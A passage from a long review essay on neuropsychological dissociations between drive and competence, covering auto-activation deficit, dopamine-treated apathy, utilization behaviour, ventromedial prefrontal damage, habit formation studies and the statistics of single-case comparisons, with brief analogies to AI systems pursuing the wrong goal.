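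The patients adjusted their force to instructions as well as the Parkinson's group did, so weak hands or trouble grading a squeeze cannot explain their inactivity. Their skin responses to the sums of money were also similar to the Parkinson's group's, so they probably still cared about money in some sense. But unlike the Parkinson's patients, they did not adjust their grip to the size of the sum. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

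Could the patients simply have found squeezing more unpleasant? Pessiglione's model of the task helps here. Write *F* for force as a share of a person's maximum and *R* for the money at stake. Leaving out fatigue, the value of a squeeze is

*V* = (1 + *kR*)*F* − *cF*/(1 − *F*)

where *k* is sensitivity to reward and *c* is sensitivity to effort. The benefit grows in proportion to force, while the cost shoots up as force approaches the maximum. Setting the slope of *V* to zero gives the best force, *F* = 1 − √(*c*/(1 + *kR*)).

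If *k* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.25, the person should squeeze at 56% of maximum for €1 and at 75% for €10. Doubling *c* lowers these figures to 38% and 65%, so someone who dislikes effort squeezes less but still tries harder for more money. If *k* is zero and *c* is back at 0.25, the person should squeeze at 50% for either sum, which is the pattern in auto-activation deficit. However, the model has only one number for reward sensitivity, so Schmidt and colleagues needed the skin measurements to distinguish a person who is indifferent to the money from one whose interest in it doesn't affect his grip.

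According to Pessiglione, Parkinson's disease itself lowers sensitivity to reward, and medication raises it again. That makes the grip result more striking, because the patients did worse than a comparison group that was already impaired. It also makes the skin result weaker, because matching that group does not show that the patients responded normally. Moreover, skin conductance measures arousal, which a person might feel at the sight of a large sum without wanting it in the ordinary way.

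*Why Don't You Try Harder?*, a study of major depression, found that money also raised depressed patients' grip force less than healthy people's. When more money was at stake, depressed patients felt they were working harder for the force they produced, whereas healthy people felt they were working less hard. A weak response to money on the grip task can therefore have more than one cause.

The experiment fits Habib's account well, but it doesn't refute Laplane's. If the frontal cortex stays inactive until something external activates it, an instruction might activate it even when money does not.

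### Dopamine and patient KD

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a patient who lost his drive and later regained it. KD was 41 when he had strokes in the inner part of the pallidum on both sides. He had been outgoing and became withdrawn. He lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit. He was a music enthusiast, but when he moved flat he never set up his stereo, because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was normal and he was not depressed, but he scored 8 out of 12 on a scale of lost initiative and interest, where anything above 4 is abnormal.

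Adam and colleagues measured KD's eye movements in two tasks. In the first, a light turned from red to amber to green, and he had to look at a target as soon as he could after green. The reward started at 150 pence and shrank exponentially with delay. Looking after 63 milliseconds earned about 80 pence, and looking after 280 milliseconds earned about 9. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to react, so to earn the large rewards they have to guess when green will come, and looking too early costs them 10 pence. In the second task, a target appeared on the left or the right, and only one side paid. The paying side changed every 10 to 14 trials. Healthy people look slightly faster towards the side that pays.

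| | Looking to paying side | Looking to other side | Early responses to the light | Average winnings per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 206 ms | 219 ms | 42% | 18p |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms | 236 ms | 8% | 14p |
| KD one hour after levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms | 14%, rising to 43% | higher than before |
| KD on long-term levodopa | 206 ms | 242 ms | 33% | 23p |
| KD after four weeks off it | no significant difference | no significant difference | much reduced | 14p |
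| KD on ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms | 45% | 27p |

Before treatment, the prospect of money did not make KD any faster, and he rarely gambled on the light. The doctors then gave him a single 100-milligram dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and within an hour he was distinguishing between the two sides. They gradually increased the treatment to a long-acting preparation three times a day, and his apathy improved moderately. After a four-week break, they switched him to ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, and raised the dose to 4 milligrams a day. He became more talkative and more interested in his surroundings, and he found a job. His score on the apathy scale fell to 4, within the normal range.

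Practice can't fully explain his improvement, because on levodopa he became faster only towards the rewarded side, and he lost that advantage when he stopped taking it. The drug doesn't simply make everyone more motivated, since the same single dose had no significant effect on winnings or reaction times in the light task when 12 healthy volunteers took it in a blinded trial. Caution about the 10-pence fine might explain his performance in the light task, but not in the other task, which had no fine.

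KD's case is the best evidence in this literature that a person can keep the ability to act while lacking the drive to use it. An hour is too short for him to have relearned much, and he evidently still knew how to find a job. But he is only one patient, and Adam and colleagues describe blinding only for the healthy volunteers. They also did not measure his emotional response to money, so it is unclear whether he had stopped valuing rewards or, like Schmidt's patients, valued them without acting on them.

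### Drive and planning recover separately

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) reports a three-year follow-up of LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart stopped after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he neither spoke nor started anything unless someone prompted him, and he described his mind as completely empty. His doctors raised his dose of levodopa, a dopamine drug, to 750 milligrams a day, but stopped the treatment when it had no effect. Palmisano and colleagues note that the evidence for dopamine drugs in such patients is still largely anecdotal.

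Even so, LD's scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75% between 15 and 36 months after the overdose. He went shopping regularly, chose films to watch and said he had begun to dream again. His executive functions recovered much less. When asked to name the rules he had used to sort cards, he gave two correct answers at 15 months and three at 36, whereas a healthy person would give about 14. His free recall of a word list fell from 15 to 13, compared with an expected 39. He still depended on other people to plan anything complicated.

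The patient scored 99 and then 92 on Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence, close to the average of 100. These scores are hard to reconcile with Duncan's view that fluid intelligence and executive control are largely the same thing.

Riveros and colleagues somewhat overstate how stable the executive deficits were. LD's letter fluency rose from 3 words to 9 (the norm is 16), and his score on the hardest part of the Stroop test went from 16 to 29 (the norm is 45). A 75% gain on a rating scale is also hard to compare with gains on timed tests. But the gap between his drive and his planning is probably too wide for these problems to explain.

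Habib's review describes a travelling salesman of 58 who had two small strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the basal ganglia back to the cortex. At first he had trouble with memory and abstract reasoning, and he showed a profound loss of initiative. His memory and reasoning recovered over the following year, but he still spent his days in an armchair.

Riveros and colleagues attribute LD's recovery to the location of his injuries. In current models, separate loops run through the basal ganglia, with the lower (ventral) parts serving motivation and the upper (dorsal) parts serving planning and reasoning. LD's damage was mostly in the upper parts. Two earlier patients with damage to the pallidum on both sides fit this division. One, whom Mori and colleagues described in 1996, had damage to the lower part and lost self-activation without any executive deficit. The other, whom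 Haaxma and colleagues described in 1993, had damage to the upper part and had executive deficits but kept self-activation. Together, the two cases appear to form a double dissociation.

Another patient kept normal executive functions after a methadone overdose damaged the lower pallidum on both sides, but developed what looked like severe depression. This patient felt guilt and hopelessness, which patients with auto-activation deficit lack. Damage in much the same place can apparently disturb motivation in quite different ways.

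Such a clean separation is rare. Besides LD, Riveros and colleagues cite only these three patients in whom motivation and cognition were dissociated. Milder apathy is common, and Pessiglione estimates that it affects 35% of people after a stroke, but it usually occurs alongside other problems. Executive deficits often accompany auto-activation deficit too. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had both and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive. The typical patient has therefore lost some competence along with the drive to use it, so the case for separating the two depends on a few unusual people.

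### When objects do the prompting

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with almost the opposite problem. They acted too readily on whatever lay in front of them, which he called utilization behaviour. *Sense of agency in health and disease* (Moore and Fletcher, 2012) gives the example of a patient who sees a pair of spectacles and puts them on, then sees a second pair and puts those on over the first. The movements are skilful and suit the object, but they serve no apparent purpose.

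A whole setting can also prompt action, which Lhermitte called environmental dependency syndrome. When one of his patients heard that he was in an art gallery, he began to look around and comment on the pictures. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) mentions a former teacher who started to teach his doctors when he found himself in a lecture room with a board and pens.

In Lhermitte's test, the examiner brings an everyday object, such as a glass, into view and then within reach of the patient's hand. A healthy person usually asks what to do with it, but the patient uses it. Handing somebody a glass looks like a request to use it, so Shallice and colleagues devised an "incidental" version, in which the objects lie to one side while the patient is busy with something else. In a third method, from Besnard and colleagues, patients describe an everyday activity aloud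 and the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects.

How often utilization behaviour is found depends heavily on the testing method. Besnard's group tried all three methods on 30 patients with frontal damage and found the behaviour in none with the incidental version, 3 with Lhermitte's and 12 with their own. Estimates for frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes, also vary widely. Two studies found the behaviour in about 80% of patients and a third found it in none, although the patients also differed in age and length of illness.

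Lhermitte thought that the parietal lobes prompt people to reach for objects and that the frontal lobes normally restrain this tendency. In Shallice's similar explanation, familiar objects activate routines, such as cutting when one sees scissors, and the routines compete until the strongest wins. In his account, a supervisory system can strengthen or suppress a routine to suit the person's current aims. Without it, the objects a person sees determine which routine wins.

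If failed inhibition fully explained why patients use objects put in front of them, they should also do badly on other tests of inhibition, such as the Stroop. Besnard and colleagues found some who did well. They suspect that the patients misjudge what the examiner wants. On this view, a patient who drinks from the glass is trying to cooperate, and his behaviour is weak evidence about whether objects control him.

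Objects also don't trigger actions quite as mechanically as the classic descriptions suggest. *A direct effect of perception on action when grasping a cup* cites a patient with a degenerative brain disease who made unwanted movements towards a cup when the task was to grasp it but not when the task was to point at it. Turning the cup upside down also weakened the effect. The patient's goal therefore still influenced the response to the cup, even when it failed to prevent the wrong action.

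Goldberg's theory connects these patients with the inert ones. He proposed that one system, near the midline of the frontal lobes, produces actions from within, while another, on the outer side, produces actions in response to the surroundings. Damage to the midline system should reduce a person's own initiatives and leave them acting mainly in response to their surroundings. On this theory, it is puzzling that the woman on the beach did nothing about the umbrella beside her. Perhaps her injury weakened both systems, or perhaps people prompt action more effectively than objects do. The two conditions overlap in the brain, since damage to the caudate nucleus can lead to either, and Habib has seen loss of interest and disinhibited behaviour in the same patient.

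Patients with utilization behaviour usually say that they meant to do what they did. Moore and Fletcher contrast them with patients who have an "anarchic hand", which also reaches for things without their intending it. Those patients object, and sometimes hold the hand down with the other one. Moore and Fletcher argue that these patients notice the conflict because they still have access to their own goals, whereas a patient with utilization behaviour lacks this access, sees his hand putting on spectacles and assumes that he must have wanted them. Healthy people similarly justify choices they never made when an experimenter secretly swaps the option they chose for another.

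This makes it riskier to identify a patient's goal by asking him. If the errand patient had said he felt like browsing, it would have been hard to know whether to believe him.

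## Intact skill with changed or outdated aims

Some people still plan and act for themselves but pursue things that harm them, or that they no longer have any reason to want. They come closer to resembling a machine that skilfully pursues the wrong thing. Patients who get stuck in one shop, or who sit in silence until someone speaks to them, don't much resemble such a machine.

### EVR and the two-hour restaurant decision

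A patient known as EVR lived prudently and responsibly until he was 35, when surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). This region lies near the midline, just above the eye sockets. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the case in 1985.

EVR had been a successful accountant. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he then drifted through several jobs, got divorced twice in two years and went bankrupt in a venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. His intellect and memory were still above average, so people took him for a malingerer. Small decisions were hard for him too. Choosing a restaurant could take two hours or more, and *Economic and social values in the brain* describes him going through each restaurant's seating plan and menu.

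In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio found that the patient still knew how to behave. Given hypothetical situations, he could think of ways to handle an awkward social problem, foresee the consequences of each and reason about moral dilemmas as well as healthy people could.

His aims might have changed, so that he cared less about security and more about excitement, for example. Or his aims might have stayed the same while he became bad at judging how well each option served them. The case of Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron bar through the front of his head in 1848, shows how hard it can be to tell which has happened. Gage would not part with some pebbles from a riverbed for $1,000. His doctor thought he could no longer judge sums of money, but Gage would also have refused if he had come to value the pebbles more than the money.

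Someone with unusual aims should still make consistent choices, whereas someone who values things erratically will contradict himself. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked people with ventromedial damage to choose between many pairs of foods, colours or famous people. The patients were more likely than healthy people to prefer A to B, B to C and then C to A. No stable set of aims fits such choices, so the result favours faulty valuation over unusual aims, though most of the patients' choices were still consistent.

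The best-known test of such patients is a card game that Antoine Bechara and colleagues devised in 1994. Two of the four decks pay well but carry occasional penalties that outweigh the winnings. The other two pay less but yield a net gain. Healthy people gradually move to the lower-paying decks, while patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the losing ones. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* explains that Bechara's group thought the patients might be too sensitive to reward, not sensitive enough to punishment, or indifferent to the future. The group made a second version in which the penalty came first and the reward later. The good decks now had the largest penalties and the largest rewards, so patients with either of the first two problems should have done well. The patients still chose badly, which pointed to indifference to the future.

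That would be a kind of change in aims, because a person who cares only about the present wants something different from a person who saves. But the original game is flawed because the costly decks look better for the first several cards, so a player has to give up an early preference to do well. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards in 2005 so that the losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage performed normally. They may have struggled with the original game because they had trouble updating a value that had gone out of date.

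Ventromedial damage can improve some choices. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compares 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had damage on one side of the medial frontal lobe and one man, MJ, who had rare damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, then bet money on it. Previous bets influenced the next ones less in the patients than in healthy people. MJ's personality had nevertheless changed after his brain haemorrhage, and he went to a clinic only after someone else prompted him.

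EVR only partly resembles an AI system with the wrong goal. Ngo describes an agent with separate parts for predicting and scoring results. In those terms, EVR still predicted results well, but his scoring had become unreliable, whereas an agent with the wrong goal scores results reliably but favours the wrong ones.

### Compulsive gambling on dopamine drugs

KD, the man who couldn't be bothered to set up his stereo, recovered his drive on ropinirole. The same drug can give people with Parkinson's disease more drive than they want. Doctors prescribe ropinirole and pramipexole, dopamine agonists that imitate dopamine at its receptors, to make movement easier. Some patients then start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, problems that clinicians call impulse control disorders.

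Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients for the largest survey, published in 2010. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that they chose patients at random from scheduled clinic visits in the United States and Canada, and that a manufacturer supported the study. When Weintraub first presented the results, MDedge reported that 17% of the patients on agonists had a current impulse control disorder, against 7% of the others. All four disorders were more common among patients on the drugs: compulsive buying (7.2% against 2.9%), binge eating (5.6% against 1.7%), compulsive sexual behaviour (4.4% against 1.7%) and gambling (3.5% against 1.6%).

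A one-time survey misses people whose problems have ended or have yet to begin. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol, Artaud and colleagues (2018) followed patients from early in the disease for up to five years. They estimated that 46% of the 306 patients without an impulse control disorder at the start would develop one within five years. The figure was 52% for patients who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12% for those who never had.

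Other studies find a similar contrast but different totals. A Luxembourg study, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020), found signs of a disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients not taking them. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of people without Parkinson's. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that in ICARUS, a large study, between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients had a disorder at any given time over two years. Some of this variation probably comes from how researchers ask. The Luxembourg team, for example, counted anyone who scored at least 1 on a single item of a rating scale.

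Doctors don't assign agonists at random, so the comparison alone can't prove that the drugs cause these disorders. For instance, doctors tend to give them to younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway. Timing is better evidence. *Pathological Gambling Caused by Drugs Used to Treat Parkinson Disease* (Dodd et al., 2005) described 11 patients who had taken up gambling, seven of them within three months of starting an agonist or raising the dose. The other four took longer to start gambling, but they stopped when they came off the drug. Corvol and colleagues also found that disorders gradually resolved after people stopped taking agonists, and the Spanish researchers found that the risk rose with the dose.

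The risk also seems to depend on which agonist is used. In Hong Kong, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Impulse control and related behavioral disorders (ICRD) in Idiopathic Parkinson’s Disease*, found a lower risk with bromocriptine than with pramipexole or ropinirole. Data on recovery are scarcer. Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, knew of only four earlier reports on how often these behaviours go away.

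This is probably the closest thing in neurology to changing what a person pursues and then changing it back. The gambler acts without prompting and may be quite capable of raising money, getting to a casino and hiding his losses from his family.

But the drug may strengthen an existing want until it outweighs the others, rather than create a new goal. Food, sex, shopping and the chance of winning attract most people to some degree, and the Spanish patients with disorders were more likely than the others to have had such a disorder before. Someone who gambles compulsively can also still want to keep his savings, in which case he has conflicting goals and keeps acting on the wrong one. The surveys counted compulsions and did not establish that the same people could still plan and solve problems normally. The ICARUS analysis cites evidence that patients with particular frontal problems are more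 prone to these disorders on medication, so some patients with the disorders may have had weaker control before taking the drug.

### Spoiling the reward

Aims can become outdated without injury or drugs when circumstances change but behaviour doesn't. Psychologists test for this with outcome devaluation. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, they return the rat to the lever but deliver no food.

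The last step matters because a rat that received pellets could learn that pressing now produces something nasty. Without them, it has to rely on what it already knows. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the change in the food should directly affect pressing only if the rat knows that pressing produces that food and can take into account that it no longer wants the food. A rat that presses less is therefore acting on a goal.

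An animal might also press a lever less just because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a way to rule this out. Mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink, and before each test they filled up on either that flavour or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less when they had filled up on the flavour that the lever produced than when they had filled up on the other one.

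In 1982, Adams compared rats that had earned food with 100 lever presses with rats that had done so with 500. After he spoiled the food, the first group pressed less than rats whose food was still good, while the second group pressed just as much.

The usual explanation is that practice builds a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers pressing directly and the food no longer influences it. The rat still presses as skilfully as before. By Langosco's test, it would count as following a fixed routine rather than pursuing a wrong goal, because its pressing no longer depends on a goal.

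Killcross and Coutureau found in 2003 that brain lesions can doubly dissociate acting on a goal from acting from habit. Damage to one part of the rat's prefrontal cortex made pressing insensitive to devaluation even after little training, while damage to a neighbouring part kept it sensitive even after a great deal of training.

Overtraining doesn't always produce habits, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that many studies found no habits after extensive training, and cites a classic experiment in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food. De Wit and colleagues mention similar evidence that rats stay goal-directed if they can choose between responses while learning.

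### Five failures to create human habits

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that overtraining creates habits in people. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, ate one until they were tired of it, and then went back to the keys. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it. De Wit and colleagues later tried five times to create habits by giving people more training.

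| Experiment | Task | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
| 2 | Press a key to win coins | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| 3A and 3B | Press a key to earn snacks | 1 day | 3 days |

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the experiments. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so participants no longer had any reason to protect it. They cut their responses for that wrist by 74% on average and for the other by 2%. In experiment 3B, people who trained for three days had pressed about 11,400 times, compared with 2,100 for those who trained for one day, but they cut back on the unwanted snack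 just as readily.

The training may still have been too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. But in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, Pool, Gera and colleagues repeated Tricomi's experiment with more than 300 people in four laboratories. They registered their analysis in advance and again found no significant effect of training. In an exploratory analysis, people with little stress and anxiety seemed to become more habitual with training, while those with more seemed habitual from the start.

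Most participants in both of Pool's training groups barely changed their behaviour after devaluation. Pool and colleagues took this to mean that the task can create habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation: many of these people still wanted the snack, because they didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later.

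Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the outcomes a loss. This time most people adjusted, including 31 of 55 after one day of training and 40 of 52 after three. People who trained longer tended to be more flexible, the opposite of what one would expect if training had built habits. People also changed their behaviour less if their ratings suggested that the spoiled outcome still had some appeal, and a reanalysis of Pool's data found a similar link. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and even the least flexible group rated the spoiled outcome far below the other one, so remaining appeal can't explain every case. Still, when someone keeps working for a spoiled reward, an observer should first check whether it is spoiled for that person.

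The clearest evidence of human habits comes from a study by Hardwick (2019), in which 22 people practised matching four symbols to keys 4,000 times over four days. The researchers then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. People learned the new arrangement about as quickly as they did after minimal practice. But when they had to respond in time with a tone and saw the symbol only 300 to 600 milliseconds before it, they often pressed the old key. Hardwick concludes that practice makes people prepare the old response automatically, and that a slower, goal-directed process usually replaces it before they act.

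Time pressure reveals habits much less after devaluation than after a change in the correct responses. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) trained two groups in the same way for six days, then tested them differently. In the group whose correct responses changed, old responses fell by 19 percentage points when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds to prepare instead of 0.2 to 0.5. In the devaluation group, people withheld about 83% of their responses to devalued outcomes even in the shortest window, and more time did not significantly raise this percentage. An index that corrected for people's general reluctance to respond under pressure improved with more time, but only slightly. Some slips may have been memory failures, because participants' knowledge of which signal led to which outcome had fallen from 93% to 79% over the week, and those who remembered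 less tended to slip more.

Changing the correct key changes how to reach the goal but not the goal itself, so pressing the old key is a sign of an outdated skill. Devaluation changes whether the goal is worth pursuing, and the evidence for human habits from that test is weak. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports no better evidence from another standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

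Some patients ignore devaluation, including people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. De Wit and colleagues suspect that these patients have weak goal-directed control, and that their habits may be no stronger than anyone else's. In one study, such patients' failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome. Brain scans also link the ability to adjust after devaluation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that EVR lost. Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017) found in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that people with damage there were worse at shifting their choices away from a food they had just eaten their fill of. This fits the view that EVR's choices had stopped following his values.

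### Damage before values are learned

EVR had 35 years to learn his values before his injury. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults who were injured before they had that chance. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man who had a tumour removed from his right frontal lobe at three months old.

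Both had learned to talk, gone to school and developed normal basic mental abilities, and they had grown up in stable homes. But they lied and stole, punishment had little effect on them, and they showed no remorse. Their siblings had no such problems. As adults, the two made no realistic plans for the future, and they did badly in Bechara's card game.

EVR could reason well about a moral dilemma on paper, but the two patients with early damage reasoned at a level typical of children, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Anderson and colleagues infer that early damage kept them from learning complex social conventions and moral rules, which people injured as adults still know but fail to apply.

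This makes the early cases more relevant than adult injuries to whether learning can produce competence without the intended goals. Both children learned language and facts but not rules of conduct, although they were exposed to all three over the same years and mostly by the same adults. The cause probably differed from that in Langosco's coin game, where the network had no trouble learning but the rewards were ambiguous. The children's parents corrected them, but the correction seems not to have worked.

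Two people is a very small sample, and their injuries differed. The woman had damage on both sides of the brain and the man only on the right. Unlike for EVR, there is no record of what either was like before the injury. A few other cases suggest the same thing. Neurologists had already described two adults with major behavioural problems who had severe frontal damage from early in life. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes a 14-year-old boy, born with a malformation in this region, who was aggressive, manipulative and callous. In 2014 Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that a small group of people with early ventromedial damage were more willing than those injured as adults to approve of breaking moral rules for personal gain. But children who get into trouble are more likely to see a neurologist, so the literature could easily be missing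 those who develop normally after similar damage.

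## How a dissociation is measured and what it can prove

Much of the evidence so far comes from single patients, such as KD with his unassembled stereo and EVR with his restaurant menus. The claim that one of them lost one ability and kept another is statistical, and it is easy to get wrong.

### One patient against twenty controls

Suppose 20 healthy people take an errands test and score 50 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 8. A patient scores 22, which is 3.5 standard deviations below the mean. If 50 and 8 were the true mean and standard deviation for all healthy people, only about one in 4,300 would score that low.

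But they are the figures for 20 people, and another 20 would give slightly different ones. In 1998 Crawford and Howell proposed a test that allows for this by treating the patient as a sample of one:

*t* = (patient's score − control mean) / (SD × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

Here *n* is the number of controls. With 20 of them the square root is about 1.025, so *t* = −28/8.2 ≈ −3.42. Under the *t* distribution for a group this size, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, a healthy person has about a one in 700 chance of scoring so low. With five controls and the same mean and SD, *t* would be about −3.20 and the chance about one in 60. The patient is still probably impaired, but much of the original certainty came from treating the controls' mean and SD as if they were those of the whole healthy population.

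The test is better at avoiding false alarms than at finding real losses. At the conventional 5% level, the cut-off in this example is just under 36 points. Suppose an injury lowers every patient's score by 16 points. A patient who would have scored 50 now scores 34 and counts as impaired, but one who would have scored 60 now scores 44 and passes. Roughly four in ten such patients would pass. Testing more controls would hardly help, because the patient's own score before the injury would still be unknown. The *singcar vignette*, a guide to software for these tests, describes the inability to control missed deficits as inherent in the design. This matters especially for dissociations, because claiming one means claiming that some ability is normal.

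### Comparing the two scores with each other

Suppose another patient scores 35 on the errands test and 37 on a vocabulary test with the same mean and spread. The two-point difference is trivial, and he may well be equally impaired on both. But the cut-off falls between the two scores, so the usual criteria classify his ability to run errands as impaired and his vocabulary as intact. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single-case studies* (Crawford and Garthwaite, 2005) found in simulations that patients with equal deficits very often meet conventional criteria for a dissociation.

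The gap between the scores therefore needs its own test. How surprising a gap is depends on how closely the two scores go together in healthy people. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the patient's scores in standard deviations from the control mean, and *r* is the correlation between the tests among controls, then roughly

*t* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / √((2 − 2*r*)(*n* + 1)/*n*)

Suppose the first patient, who scored 22 on errands (*z* = −3.5), scores 38 on vocabulary (*z* = −1.5), which is low but within the normal range. If the tests correlate at 0.7, *t* is about −2.5, and only about one healthy person in 50 would show so large a gap in either direction, so the gap counts as a dissociation. If they correlate at 0.2, *t* is about −1.5, and about one in seven would show such a gap, which is too common to count as one.

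Crawford's software page *Dissociations* sets out the stricter criteria that he and Garthwaite recommend, along with a more exact version of the test. Both classical and strong dissociations require an abnormal gap between the patient's scores on the two tasks. In a classical dissociation, the patient also scores significantly below controls on only one task, and in a strong dissociation, on both. *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* argues that only the abnormal gap is logically necessary, and that dropping the requirement to score below controls makes real dissociations easier to detect.

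The choice of criterion matters for Duncan's three patients, who had high Wechsler IQs but ordinary Culture Fair scores. Neither score is abnormal by ordinary norms, so the patients have no dissociation on Crawford's criteria, but they may have a large one on the simpler criterion. The simpler criterion seems right here, since someone who started well above average can lose a lot of ability and still score in the average range.

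### Harder tasks and separate abilities

A real gap in performance between two tasks may only reflect that one is harder. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from Shallice of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. This doesn't show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words, because rare words are harder and a damaged system fails at hard things first. Likewise, dividing 15 minutes between six tasks may just be harder than defining words.

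In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern, and called the combination a double dissociation. The best-known example concerns memory. After surgery on both temporal lobes, HM could repeat six digits but could not commit new events to long-term memory. Theorists of the 1960s could explain this easily, because they thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory, and HM had lost the later stage. Their theory could not explain KF, who had a severe head injury. He could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. When Elizabeth Warrington told Shallice about KF, Shallice replied that such a case was theoretically impossible.

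Difficulty can explain either patient alone but not both, as long as the scores cross in the right way. Consider two invented patients:

| | Damage | Task 1 correct | Task 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | mild | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B | severe | 10% | 20% |

Patient A may be better at task 1 than at task 2, while patient B is the reverse. One damaged system could produce all four scores if performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A would then beat B at both tasks. Shallice therefore also compared the patients with each other, requiring A to beat B at task 1 and lose to B at task 2. HM and KF meet this requirement.

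It is harder to say whether the two patients with pallidum damage, whose cases seemed to separate self-activation from executive functions, meet this standard. The comparison requires both patients' scores on the same tests, and different teams described them three years apart.

The remedy also assumes that damage never improves performance. That is usually safe, but people with damage to the medial frontal lobe were less swayed by earlier bets than healthy people were. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger pattern, the reversed association, from a framework John Dunn and Kim Kirsner published in 1988. Two tasks show a reversed association when their scores rise together across some patients or conditions and move in opposite directions across others. A single process cannot produce both patterns if each task's score always rises or always falls as that process increases.

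Even a crossover double dissociation shows only that at least two processes are at work, not that each task has its own. A singer with laryngitis may still be able to play the trumpet, and a trumpeter with a split lip can still sing. Their scores would cross, although both activities depend on lungs, hearing and a sense of rhythm. Davies gives an example in which the dissociation doesn't correspond to separate parts at all. One person has a blind spot 15 degrees from the centre of vision and another has one at 9 degrees. Each sees what the other misses, but it would be odd to say that the visual system has a 9-degree module and a 15-degree module.

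Dunn and Kirsner (2003), in *What can we infer from double dissociations?*, argued that separate mental modules cannot be validly inferred from crossed scores. Davies accepts this but denies that it is a serious problem, because no finding in any science entails the theory that explains it. KF's digit span made the theory that there is one route into memory much harder to believe than the two-route theory, though it did not prove that there are two.

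This reply seems right, and Nick Chater adds that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. But the reply also means that a dissociation is strong evidence only to the extent that the alternative explanations are weak. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damage a simple electrical system piece by piece and argue that even when a system really is modular, double dissociations will typically not reveal its modules.

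### Networks that come apart without separate parts

David Plaut's 1995 paper, whose title begins "Double dissociation without modularity", concerned deep dyslexia, in which people misread words as others with related meanings, such as "forest" as "tree". One patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Plaut offered a serious alternative to the natural inference that the brain stores the two kinds of word separately. Bullinaria (2005) describes the work in detail in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*.

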